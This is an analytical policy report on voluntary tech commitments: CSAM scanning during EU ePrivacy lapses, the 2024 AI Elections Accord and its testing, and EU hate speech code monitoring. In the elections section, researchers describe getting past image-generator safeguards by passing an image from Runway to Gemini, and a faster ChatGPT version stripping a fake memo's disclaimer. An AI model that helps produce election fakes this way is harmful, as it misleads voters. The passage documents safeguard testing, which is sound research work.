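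Bundling related reports into one also lowers the count without changing what companies detect. If 5,000 people share the same viral video, a company can file 5,000 reports, one for each user, or a single report covering them all. Bundling explains part of the fall in reports between 2023 and 2024, but the totals alone don't show how much of the fall came from companies detecting less.

The small rise in total reports in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's checks of AI training data produced 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Without those, the total would have been about 20.2 million, slightly below the 20.5 million of 2024. Amazon's reports also contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

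About 400,000 AI-linked reports remain, the figure the child safety institute Childlight uses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). More than 182,000 of these reports involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. Even the 400,000 figure is uncertain, because over 200,000 reports had too little information to show how anyone had used AI, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI*.

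Companies also often fail to label AI-generated material as such. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. A count by people who examine the images should be more reliable. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though even this figure depends on how hard its staff searched.

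### Two lapses in the EU

In December 2020, EU privacy rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging services, and Facebook responded by suspending its voluntary scanning in the EU. This was close to a test of what scanning achieves, because it stopped suddenly for a reason unrelated to the amount of abuse. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the resulting fall in reports from EU countries at about 58%, and IWF says the fall took just 18 weeks.

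The EU then created a temporary exemption that allowed messaging, webmail and internet telephone services to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse (Digital Watch, *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, 2026). In April 2024 the EU extended it until 3 April 2026 (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

EU governments backed the Commission's proposal to extend the exemption a second time, by two years, but the European Parliament wanted a narrower exemption, and talks broke down on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April. NCMEC said platforms were "no longer able to voluntarily detect and remove" abuse material in the EU.

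*Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning for child abuse* (Tar, 2026) reported three weeks later that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap were still scanning private communications, despite a greater risk of legal challenges. In June, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips about child abuse a month and that the expiry had not changed this.

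Parliament adopted a new position on 9 July (Council of the EU, 2026), and governments approved the renewed exemption two weeks later. The exemption took effect on 31 July, after a gap of 17 weeks, and runs until 3 April 2028. After the first lapse, reports fell by 58% over a slightly longer period.

| | First lapse | Second lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2020 | 3 April 2026 |
| What large companies did | Facebook stopped scanning | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued |
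| Reports | Down about 58% across the EU in 18 weeks | German police tips still above 10,000 a month in June |

### What the fall proves

The 2020 fall in reports is good evidence that scanning produces reports. Abuse in Europe is very unlikely to have more than halved within weeks of a change in privacy law, so much of the material missing from the reports was probably still circulating. A comparison with reports from outside the EU over the same weeks would strengthen the case if it ruled out a worldwide fall.

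The second lapse, in 2026, doesn't contradict this. Tips kept coming after the law changed, but companies that go on scanning can't show what happens when scanning stops. The lapse tested only whether companies needed the exemption to continue, and for about four months at least four of them apparently didn't. The German figure is also a weak test, since it covers one country and may include tips about public posts, which the exemption never covered.

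Neither lapse shows how many children scanning protects. A 58% fall in reports doesn't mean police missed 58% of the victims they would otherwise have found, because some of the lost reports would have concerned old or duplicate images, while a single one might have led police to a child who was still being abused.

Facebook had supported the Voluntary Principles for nine months when it suspended scanning during the earlier lapse. This didn't break its pledge, because the principles allow for "legal and privacy considerations". In the 2026 lapse, four supporters of the principles kept scanning at some legal risk. The pledge was in place both times, so it can't explain the difference. The four companies may have expected a quick renewal, or feared being blamed if reports collapsed again.

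### The privacy objection

Scanning a messaging service means checking the private messages of people who aren't suspected of anything. Parliament had previously refused to extend the exemption without review by a judge. According to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, it later accepted that courts couldn't easily approve this kind of scanning and asked only that encrypted messages stay excluded. The version that governments adopted still excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported.

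The same disagreement has held up a permanent law for four years. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute over whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan those under suspicion.

Supporters of scanning reply that matching known images intrudes very little, because no human reviewer has to look at the original picture, as PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* points out. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* adds that the detection systems already exist and lack only a clear legal basis. Thorn makes detection software, so it has a commercial interest in whether scanning is allowed. More than 240 organisations, including helplines and survivors' groups, condemned the failure to renew the exemption in time.

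The reply works well for known images, because a match is rarely wrong and nobody has a legitimate reason to send the file. It is weaker for grooming, because software must analyse what people write to each other. The 58% figure doesn't settle the argument either, because someone can accept that scanning finds a great deal of abuse and still object to searching everyone's messages.

Scanning only suspects would intrude on far fewer people, but somebody would have to identify the suspects first. User reports and leads like those shared through Lantern could identify some of them. These sources would miss an offender whom nobody had reported and whose only trace was a known abuse file in a private message.

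## Did companies keep their 2024 promises on AI and elections?

The companies that signed the 2024 accord on AI and elections started marking much of what their AI tools produced. But several tools still made election fakes on request, and platforms often failed to tell users that an image came from AI. This evidence comes from the companies' accounts and from outsiders who asked AI tools for election fakes or posted AI images to see whether platforms would label them. eSafety demanded answers from companies about child abuse, but no regulator could demand them about the elections accord.

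### What the companies signed

Twenty companies signed the AI Elections Accord at its launch on 16 February 2024. Six more had joined by May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 in total.

The accord covers "deceptive AI election content", defined as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that misrepresent the appearance, words or actions of candidates, election officials or other key figures, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. A chatbot's written answer giving the wrong polling date falls outside the definition. A fake photo of ballots in a dumpster arguably does too, because it shows no candidate or official, although testers have often asked AI tools for such images. The companies also excluded research models and tools meant mainly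 for businesses.

| Commitment, through 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Develop ways to identify AI content and prove where media came from | Audits of labels, from 2025 onwards |
| Assess their models for election risks | Companies' statements; outsiders' tests of the same tools |
| Seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms | Audits of labels, from 2025 onwards |
| Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect | Companies' statements |
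| Share good practice and explore sharing tools | Companies' statements |
| Tell the public what they are doing | The Brennan Center's assessment |
| Continue to engage with civil society and academics | Companies' statements |
| Support public awareness | Companies' statements |

None of the accord's eight commitments requires a company to make its tools refuse a request. Prevention is one of the accord's seven broader goals, but a company could pursue it just by "researching" precautions. The companies also didn't promise to ban deceptive content from their platforms. There was a reason not to, since a ban could remove parody too, and under the Munich Security Conference text, platforms should take care with satirical and political expression.

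The accord's lack of any agreed measure of progress or outside audit is harder to defend. Civil society groups weren't parties to it, so they had no formal role in checking it. Microsoft's Dave Leichtman told CyberScoop that people could judge the results after the election, and said he hoped critics such as the Brennan Center would approve.

### What the companies reported

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the companies' commitments in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It examined three opportunities that signatories had to report on their progress: a letter from US senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and the centre's own request in December. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported.

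Warner got some information from 85% of companies. Fewer than half posted an update on the website, and 12 of the 27 replied to the centre. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of their commitments.

These figures measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted every claim as true, and 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report. Google earned "met" on public education for its letter to Warner, which mentioned a €25 million investment in media literacy, but only "partly met" for its website update. The update gave fewer details, which doesn't necessarily mean Google had done less by September. In its notes on Adobe, the Brennan Center (2025) also repeatedly faulted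 the company for things Adobe didn't mention.

A company would therefore score badly if it didn't reply to the Brennan Center, even if it labelled every AI image. It could also score well without labelling any, by sending a detailed but dishonest reply. The ratings are relevant to one commitment, to be transparent with the public, but a company could keep that promise by publishing its policies without replying to the Brennan Center.

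In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, the companies reported some real changes. OpenAI added information about their origin to images from its DALL·E 3 model, and LinkedIn and TikTok began reading such information. In May 2024 Meta started labelling images made with other companies' tools. Microsoft said its training sessions had reached more than 4,700 people in 23 countries.

Other entries are less impressive. Meta listed a disclosure rule for political advertisers that dated from January 2024, before the accord. LG AI Research listed a productivity chatbot for LG's own employees, a type of business tool the accord excludes. The Brennan Center praised LG and five other companies for responding every time.

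### Asking the tools for fakes

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, tested image generators in February 2024, the month of the signing, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren't great*. CCDH (2024) tried 40 prompts about the US election on ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Midjourney. One prompt asked for an image of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed. WHDH reported that CCDH counted an image as misleading only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors.

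The four tools produced misleading images in 41% of runs. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%, according to Dawn. If each tool had the same number of runs, the other three averaged about 33%.

Those three belonged to companies that signed the accord, and Midjourney never signed. The accord probably didn't cause the signatories' better results, because they could hardly have rebuilt their tools within days of signing. The more careful companies had probably chosen to sign.

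X had signed the accord, but Grok, the AI tool on X, rejected none of the 60 election prompts that CCDH gave it before the November election, according to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. Grok's developer, xAI, had not signed. Midjourney had made its own pledge to block images of Biden and Donald Trump, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* found that it still produced misleading ones in 50% of tests.

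Some restrictions loosened after 2024. Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive chatbots in tests by the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, but an October 2025 release allowed realistic images of Biden and Trump, according to Columbia Journalism Review. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, then asked Google's newer image tool, Nano Banana Pro, to illustrate 30 false claims. It produced all 30 images on the first attempt, including one of people rifling through a ballot drop box in Arizona.

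Google did not break the accord when it later relaxed its rules, because the commitments ran only "through 2024". The accord may have restrained Google while it lasted. But Google could also have been cautious because 2024 had an unusually high number of elections, or have relaxed its rules later to keep up with competitors.

The Brennan Center made a better comparison in 2026 by using the same prompts twice. In the spring, all six image generators it tested produced fake election material. In October, one company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The headline of Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, therefore slightly overstates the findings.

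Only OpenAI improved. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had started answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark but kept an invisible one.

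Users could also get around one tool's safeguards with another. When the researchers asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead. They uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots at their request. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center described a similar problem with two versions of ChatGPT. One would make a fake government memo only if it carried a warning and came from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster version then removed the warning and inserted the real department's name. OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

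Chatbots have improved most clearly at answering voters' questions, which the accord's definition doesn't cover. In January 2024 AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested five leading models, and CyberScoop reported that they regularly gave inaccurate or false answers. In 2025 a non-profit tested chatbots on six swing states and found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT. It found no errors when it retested three of those states in 2026, according to CyberScoop. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports another researcher's finding that most answers about how to vote were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. If companies could improve this much without a specific promise, better image safeguards wouldn't prove that the accord had worked.

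### Do platforms label AI images?

Labelling an AI-generated image requires two companies to cooperate. The company whose tool makes the image attaches a signal, such as Content Credentials (signed data about a file's origin) or SynthID (Google's invisible watermark). The platform where someone posts the image must then read the signal and show a label. The signatories promised to work towards attaching such signals, but they listed reading them only as an example of how a platform might detect fakes.

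In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to several platforms, and none of them kept the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that it wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, carried out larger audits. In October 2025 it reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images and videos, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own tools. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new images and videos.

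| Platform | Did it or its owner sign the accord? | Share labelled, March 2026 | Change since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | 67% | Up |
| Pinterest | No | 67% | Up from 55% |
| YouTube | Yes | About 50% | Up |
| TikTok | Yes | About a third | Up |
| Instagram | Yes | 14% (15 of 105 images) | No increase |

Pinterest, the only one of the five platforms that neither signed nor belongs to a signatory, did as well as the best of the others. One platform is limited evidence, but these results don't suggest that signing made a difference.

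Labels work better when the AI company and the platform use the same standard. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Some images from Meta AI got a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta was marking its images with a different kind of data from Content Credentials, even though it sits on the steering committee of the group behind that standard.

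Both audits took place after the accord's commitments had ended, and they covered AI content in general rather than election fakes. Indicator called its 2025 audit the first of its kind, so there is probably no comparable figure for 2024.

Users who want to check an image themselves have little help. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one of the tools. Chatbots are no substitute, because most of them don't look for the digital labels that California now requires, as *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found. Labels also can't help when someone makes a fake with a tool that doesn't attach them.

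### Did the accord protect the 2024 elections?

Deceptive fakes circulated in 2024, though the best-known one came before the accord. In January, a robocall imitating Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Later that year, actors whom US officials linked to Russia used manipulated media against a vice-presidential candidate. Warner (2026) cites both cases but thinks they largely failed to affect the elections. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election, and PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation.

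Lists of known fakes are weak evidence of how many people saw them or what those people did next. Counts of fact-checks are also weak evidence. CCDH found that the number of fact-checks of AI images in Community Notes, the notes that users add to posts on X, was growing by 130% a month in early 2024. There may have been more fakes, or more users may have been looking for them.

Nobody appears to have swung an election with a deepfake in 2024, but this doesn't show that the accord worked, because fakes weren't hard to make that year. Anyone who wanted a fake image of a candidate could probably have got one from Grok or Midjourney.

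Company policies may have limited the damage in other ways. PolitiFact lists Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisers, TikTok's automatic labels and OpenAI's ban on using its tools for political campaigns. It also quotes the researcher Schiff, who believed that attention from campaigners, governments, researchers and the public "did matter". This is plausible, but the accord doesn't necessarily deserve credit. Meta's rule and a set of election policies that OpenAI announced in January 2024 came before the accord, so it can't have caused them, though it might have made them harder to abandon before the election.

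The most powerful video tools also weren't widely available. In May 2024 only testers could use OpenAI's Sora, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't expect to release it before that year's election. Google was about to offer its Veo model only to selected creators. Restricting access to these tools may have done more good than labelling their output, but no company had promised in the accord to restrict access.

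Voters may also have been harder to fool, or more settled in their choices, than people feared. In that case the elections would have turned out the same without any accord. None of the 2024 evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

Whether a fake changed the winner is a crude test of harm. If a false recording keeps 2,000 people from voting in a state that the winner carries by 80,000 votes, the result stands, but those people have lost their say in it. Fakes may also do slower damage. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, warned that they could further erode voters' trust in institutions, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

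### What replaced it

The companies don't appear to have renewed their commitments after 2024. In February 2025 Just Security warned that the misuse of AI in elections could be forgotten at that year's Munich conference. Meta had cited its fact-checkers in its progress report, but within a month of the accord's end it announced it would drop them in the US.

Some of the fakes in the 2025 US elections came from politicians. Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, briefly posted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani, who later won the New York City mayoral race, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In March 2026 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published an advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read out posts that Talarico had actually written. PolitiFact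 described the growing use of AI in political advertisements as a change from 2024. The accord covered only technology companies, so it did not bar campaigns from doing this.

That same month, Warner wrote to technology companies again, including Bluesky and Canva, which had never signed the accord. He described the accord and the work on Content Credentials as among "the only meaningful interventions" before the midterms. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring his requests, which were much more specific than the measures in the accord. He asked for prominent visible watermarks, rapid channels through which journalists could check suspicious media, and a public database of fakes that broke platforms' rules, among other measures.

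By June, the companies had responded unevenly. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that all three had published something about their plans. OpenAI was using SynthID and Content Credentials and had decided not to accept political ads. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* presented OpenAI's plan as building on the 2024 commitments, so the accord may have had some lasting influence on the company. Meta's statement covered labels on its platforms but not safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft didn't seem to have updated its plans, and xAI had no clear election policies.

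EconoTimes reported that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October 2026, and that 57% of those appearances were on X. The count doesn't show how many of the claims involved AI or how many voters saw them.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the candidate Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. Both companies had signed the 2024 accord, but it was no longer in effect. It would have covered the video, but not what the AI tools wrote about it.

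## What did regular measurement of the EU's codes show?

Unlike the AI elections accord, the EU's code of conduct on hate speech has had an agreed measure of progress since its first months, and no other joint government and company pledge has such a long record of outside testing. Over eight official rounds of testing between 2016 and 2025, companies became much quicker to review reported posts and removed far more of them, then lost part of that improvement. The EU's code on disinformation covers a much wider range of promises, but the evidence about it comes mainly from the companies' own reports.

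### How the hate speech test works

The four companies that first signed the hate speech code, in May 2016, made 12 commitments. The main one was to review most reported hate speech within 24 hours and remove it where necessary. Outsiders can time the companies' responses, and within months the European Commission had arranged for civil society groups to do so (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*).

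Each round lasts about six weeks. The groups look for posts that they believe break national laws against inciting violence or hatred, and report them as an ordinary user would. If the company does nothing, a group may report the post again as a trusted flagger, using a special channel that platforms give to selected organisations. The groups record how quickly the company responded, whether it removed the post and whether it told them the outcome. The Commission then publishes the combined results.

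The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* gives the overall results of the first four rounds, and the Commission's later factsheets cover the next three. The 2025 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

| When the groups tested | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all companies | Removed by Facebook | Removed by YouTube | Removed by Twitter |
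|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| Spring 2017 | 51.4% | 59.1% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| Late 2017 | 81.6% | 70.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| November–December 2018 | 88.9% | 71.7% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| November–December 2019 | 90.4% | 71% | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| March–April 2021 | 81% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| March–May 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |
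| November–December 2025 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% | – | – | – |

The Commission usually dates the 90.4% peak to 2020, when it published the result, but the groups ran the tests in late 2019, before the pandemic.

The code requires companies to review only a majority of reports within a day, so a company could fall from 90% to 51% and still comply. Even the 2022 results therefore counted as "on target". The code sets no fixed target for removals because some reported posts may be legal. The Commission considered a removal rate of 70 to 80% satisfactory, and the overall rate has been below that range in every round since 2019.

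### Why the results improved at first

The testers changed a good deal in the early years. In the first round, 12 groups in nine countries sent 600 notices (European Commission, 2016). Two years later, 39 organisations in 26 countries sent 4,392 (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, 2019). A different sample can affect the results, but it is unlikely to explain why Facebook's removal rate rose from 28% to 80% in about a year.

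Germany's NetzDG is a more serious rival explanation, since companies may have prepared for it while it was still a bill. But the overall removal rate had already doubled by the time Germany's parliament passed it in June 2017. The rate also rose in countries without such a law. Between the second and third rounds, both in 2017, it went from 17.2% to 73.8% in Spain and from 39.3% to 66.3% in the United Kingdom. Still, companies may have improved their systems for Germany and then used them everywhere, and they also knew the EU could legislate.

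There is some direct evidence that the code changed what companies did. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) reported that the video site Dailymotion and the French gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com had rewritten their rules to define hate speech more precisely "in view of their participation" in the code. YouTube's network of trusted flaggers specialising in hate speech grew from 10 organisations to 46. One group told Michalon that it had struggled to regain its trusted status from Instagram until the code made that possible. Others said that TikTok approached them to offer the status after it joined the code in 2020.

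Companies also hired many more reviewers. By 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 and Google more than 10,000. These reviewers handled all kinds of content worldwide, so the EU's hate speech code can explain only a small part of the hiring.

The code probably sped up the improvement, but the companies were facing a yearly public test and a credible threat of legislation. The Commission was therefore too generous in 2019 when it announced that the results confirmed that "self-regulation works".

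### Why they got worse after 2019

Part of the fall in removals comes from a change in who sent the notices. In the 2019 round, one Lithuanian group, the National LGBT Rights Organisation, sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020). Companies removed 94.1% of the content reported from Lithuania, which raised the EU average. The group sent only 260 notices in the next round, according to the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021).

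Excluding Lithuania, the removal rate was about 70% in 2018, 64% in 2019 and 60% in 2021. This reduces the drop between the last two rounds from eight and a half percentage points to about four, but the decline then starts a round earlier, when the Commission was still describing removals as stable.

National figures are even less reliable. One Bulgarian group sent about 100 notices in each of the 2019 and 2021 rounds. Companies removed all of the reported posts in 2019 and 45.2% in 2021, and Bulgaria's removal rate rose to 90.3% in 2022. A change in company policy seems unlikely to explain these swings.

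The slowdown in reviews in 2022 seems more likely to be real because it affected nearly every large platform. Twitter's share of notices reviewed within a day fell from 81.8% to 54.3% and Facebook's from 81.5% to 63.8%, while TikTok's rose. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 can't have caused Twitter's drop, because the testing took place between March and May, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

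The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) reports that two commissioners called on companies to provide adequate resources when the results came out. The commissioners gave no staffing figures. Groups that ran their own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought the pandemic had distracted platforms from hate speech. That may help explain the 2021 results, but it is less convincing for 2022, when reviews slowed further.

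A kinder explanation is that software had begun to remove the obvious posts before anyone reported them, leaving the groups with borderline cases. Facebook's systems were already finding 65.4% of the hate speech it removed in early 2019. If this were the main reason, removals should have fallen most for the less severe posts. They didn't:

| Type of post | Removed, 2018 | Removed, 2019 | Removed, 2021 | Removed, 2022 |
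|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for murder or violence against a group | 85.5% | 83.5% | 69% | 69.6% |
| Defamatory words or pictures about a group | 58.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 59.1% |

Almost all of the fall was in calls for violence, which should be the easiest to judge. The Lithuanian notices may have affected these figures too if many of them concerned violent posts, but the Commission doesn't report how many did.

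Companies also removed a smaller share of the posts reported by ordinary users than of those reported by trusted flaggers. The gap was 4.8 percentage points in 2018 and 25.4 points in 2022, when the average removal rate of 63.6% combined roughly 83% for trusted flaggers and 58% for everyone else. Trusted flaggers had the higher rate even though they often resend posts that a company has already declined to remove, which should make their cases harder.

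### Do companies try harder during the test?

The Commission tells companies roughly when to expect a round, but not the exact dates. Several groups told Michalon that companies could also spot the sudden change in reporting. One participant said that in the companies' European offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this affected how they handled hate speech.

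Michalon also surveyed the groups in 2019 and 2022, and most of those eligible replied. They rated how accurately the official results showed the platforms' usual behaviour, and the average was 2.7 out of 5 in both years.

Some groups also ran unofficial tests. Five of them started one in 2021, five days after the official round ended. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) compared its 658 cases with the official results from the same five countries. Companies removed 60.5% of the posts, close to the official 62.8%. But they reviewed only 75.6% within a day, down from 88.1% in the official round, and gave feedback on 45.7% of notices, down from 64.1%.

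In the next year's unofficial test, YouTube's removal rate was 37%, down from 92% in the official round a few weeks earlier, while the other platforms' rates changed much less, according to Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), in *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*. But the groups had only 269 cases across five platforms, and YouTube's figure is probably based on about 20 of them.

So the official rounds seem to overstate speed and feedback more than removals. The decline after 2019 is hard to explain by companies knowing about the test, since they had the same chance to prepare in every round.

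The official review times may overstate companies' performance for another reason. In the 2021 results, the shares reviewed within a day, two days, a week or longer add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for notices that a company never visibly dealt with. Yet companies gave feedback on only 60.3% of notices that year. The unofficial tests had a separate category for notices with no sign of a review, which made up 91% of those sent to YouTube in 2023.

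### Two missing rounds and a new method

The Commission called off the official testing rounds in 2023 and 2024 while it renegotiated the code with the companies. Civil society had no part in those negotiations. An official told Michalon that the revision was the reason for the cancellations, and someone from one of the groups said the Commission hadn't wanted to put "extra pressure" on companies during the talks. Official testing stopped just after the worst review times since early 2017.

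The Commission did pay for unofficial tests in both years. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of the groups, ran them and also published its own data from the official round in 2025. The table combines data from INACH's *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023), the 2024 results in *Monitoring Report 2024* (Berecz and Hofacker, 2024), and INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026). The removal figures cover posts that the groups reported as ordinary users.

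| Platform | Removed, 2023 | Removed, 2024 | Removed, 2025 (official) | Reviewed in 24 hours, 2023 | Reviewed in 24 hours, 2024 | Reviewed in 24 hours, 2025 (official) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 29% | 37.4% | 60.4% | 14.0% | 29.8% | 72.3% |
| Instagram | 25.9% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 13.9% | 50.0% | 82.2% |
| TikTok | 52.5% | 49.7% | 61.6% | 61.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| X | 19.3% | 39.6% | 53% | 46.6% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
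| YouTube | 12% | 10.2% | 26.9% | Under 10% | 7.2% | 19.9% |

Four of the five platforms missed the code's 24-hour target in 2023. By 2025 only YouTube missed it, according to INACH's figures. Some of the improvement came between the two unofficial tests, so it can't all be due to companies preparing for an official one. The Digital Services Act was taking effect during these years and may have helped. But Facebook's rise from 30% to 72% coincided with the return of the official test, and these data can't separate the effect of the Act from that of the test.

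According to INACH's figures, Facebook removed 71.7% of what trusted flaggers reported in 2024 and 35.5% in 2025, and Instagram's rate fell from 68.2% to 17.4%. INACH described the 2025 results as considerably better than the previous year's, including for trusted flaggers, but its figures for these two Meta platforms don't support the claim about trusted flaggers.

One reason may be confusion over how to report. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that every platform tested except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, and that many of the mistakes seemed to come from groups using the wrong channel. TikTok received 362 notices, but only 241 counted as valid. It is reasonable to correct mistakes, but it matters who decides what counts as one. If the official removal rates cover only valid cases,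 TikTok's rate leaves out a third of the notices it received.

The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. This is hard to reconcile with INACH's finding that YouTube gave no sign of having reviewed 74% of the notices sent to it. YouTube may have reviewed posts without telling anyone, or many of its cases may have been excluded as errors.

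In the 2025 round, 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices. The overall removal rate was 60.6%, which Electron Libre reported as a slight decline from 2022, but the Commission warns against comparing the two rates because the method changed so much. The longest run of comparable results in this field therefore ended in 2022.

### What removal rates leave out

A removal rate covers only the posts that somebody reported, so a platform could remove all of them while users saw more hate speech than before. The groups sent 3,634 notices in the 2022 round, while Facebook alone removed four million pieces of hate speech worldwide in the first three months of 2019. The Commission states in each factsheet that its figures don't measure how common illegal hate speech is.

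The Commission's 2019 assessment mentions one study that comes closer to measuring harm. Researchers from VOX-Pol followed about 175 people who posted hateful material on Twitter in several EU countries. The group's hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400 in the later period. Some of that fall was to be expected, because people chosen for being unusually hateful in one year will probably post less hatred in another, even if the platform does nothing. Some may also have lost their accounts and moved elsewhere, and new users may have taken their place. The Commission acknowledged that the scale of online hate speech in Europe needed more research.

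The revised code might eventually lead to measurements that are much closer to what users experience. When the Commission brought the code into the Digital Services Act framework, it encouraged signatories, but did not require them, to provide data on how far illegal posts spread before removal and what part recommendation systems played (European Commission, *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +*, 2025).

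The test also can't detect wrongful removal, because the groups report only posts they believe are illegal. A company that deleted everything anyone reported would get a perfect score. The Commission argued in 2019 that there was no sign of excessive removal, since companies took down violent threats more often than insults. The difference in removal rates shows that reviewers treated the two differently, but some of the removed insults may still have been legal.

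Companies disputed some of the reports. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the groups about 15.5% of the cases and left 30.9% of the reported posts up. If it kept all the disputed posts up, they made up about half of the posts left online, and Facebook hadn't objected to the reports about the other half.

Appeals provide a little evidence about how often posts were wrongly removed. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech decisions and restored 130,000 posts, about 12% of the number appealed. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because people who think they have been wronged are more likely to appeal, but many others don't bother, and the company was judging its own decisions.

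Counting removals has become harder too. In the 2025 round, groups found that X often blocked a post in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere, and that Meta often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it. Blocking a post only where it is illegal protects speech in other countries, but it may leave a German user's abuse of a Polish minority visible to much of its audience. Platforms also removed none of the text or video that the groups reported in Maltese, one of the EU's smaller languages, even when the groups supplied translations.

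### The disinformation code and its reports

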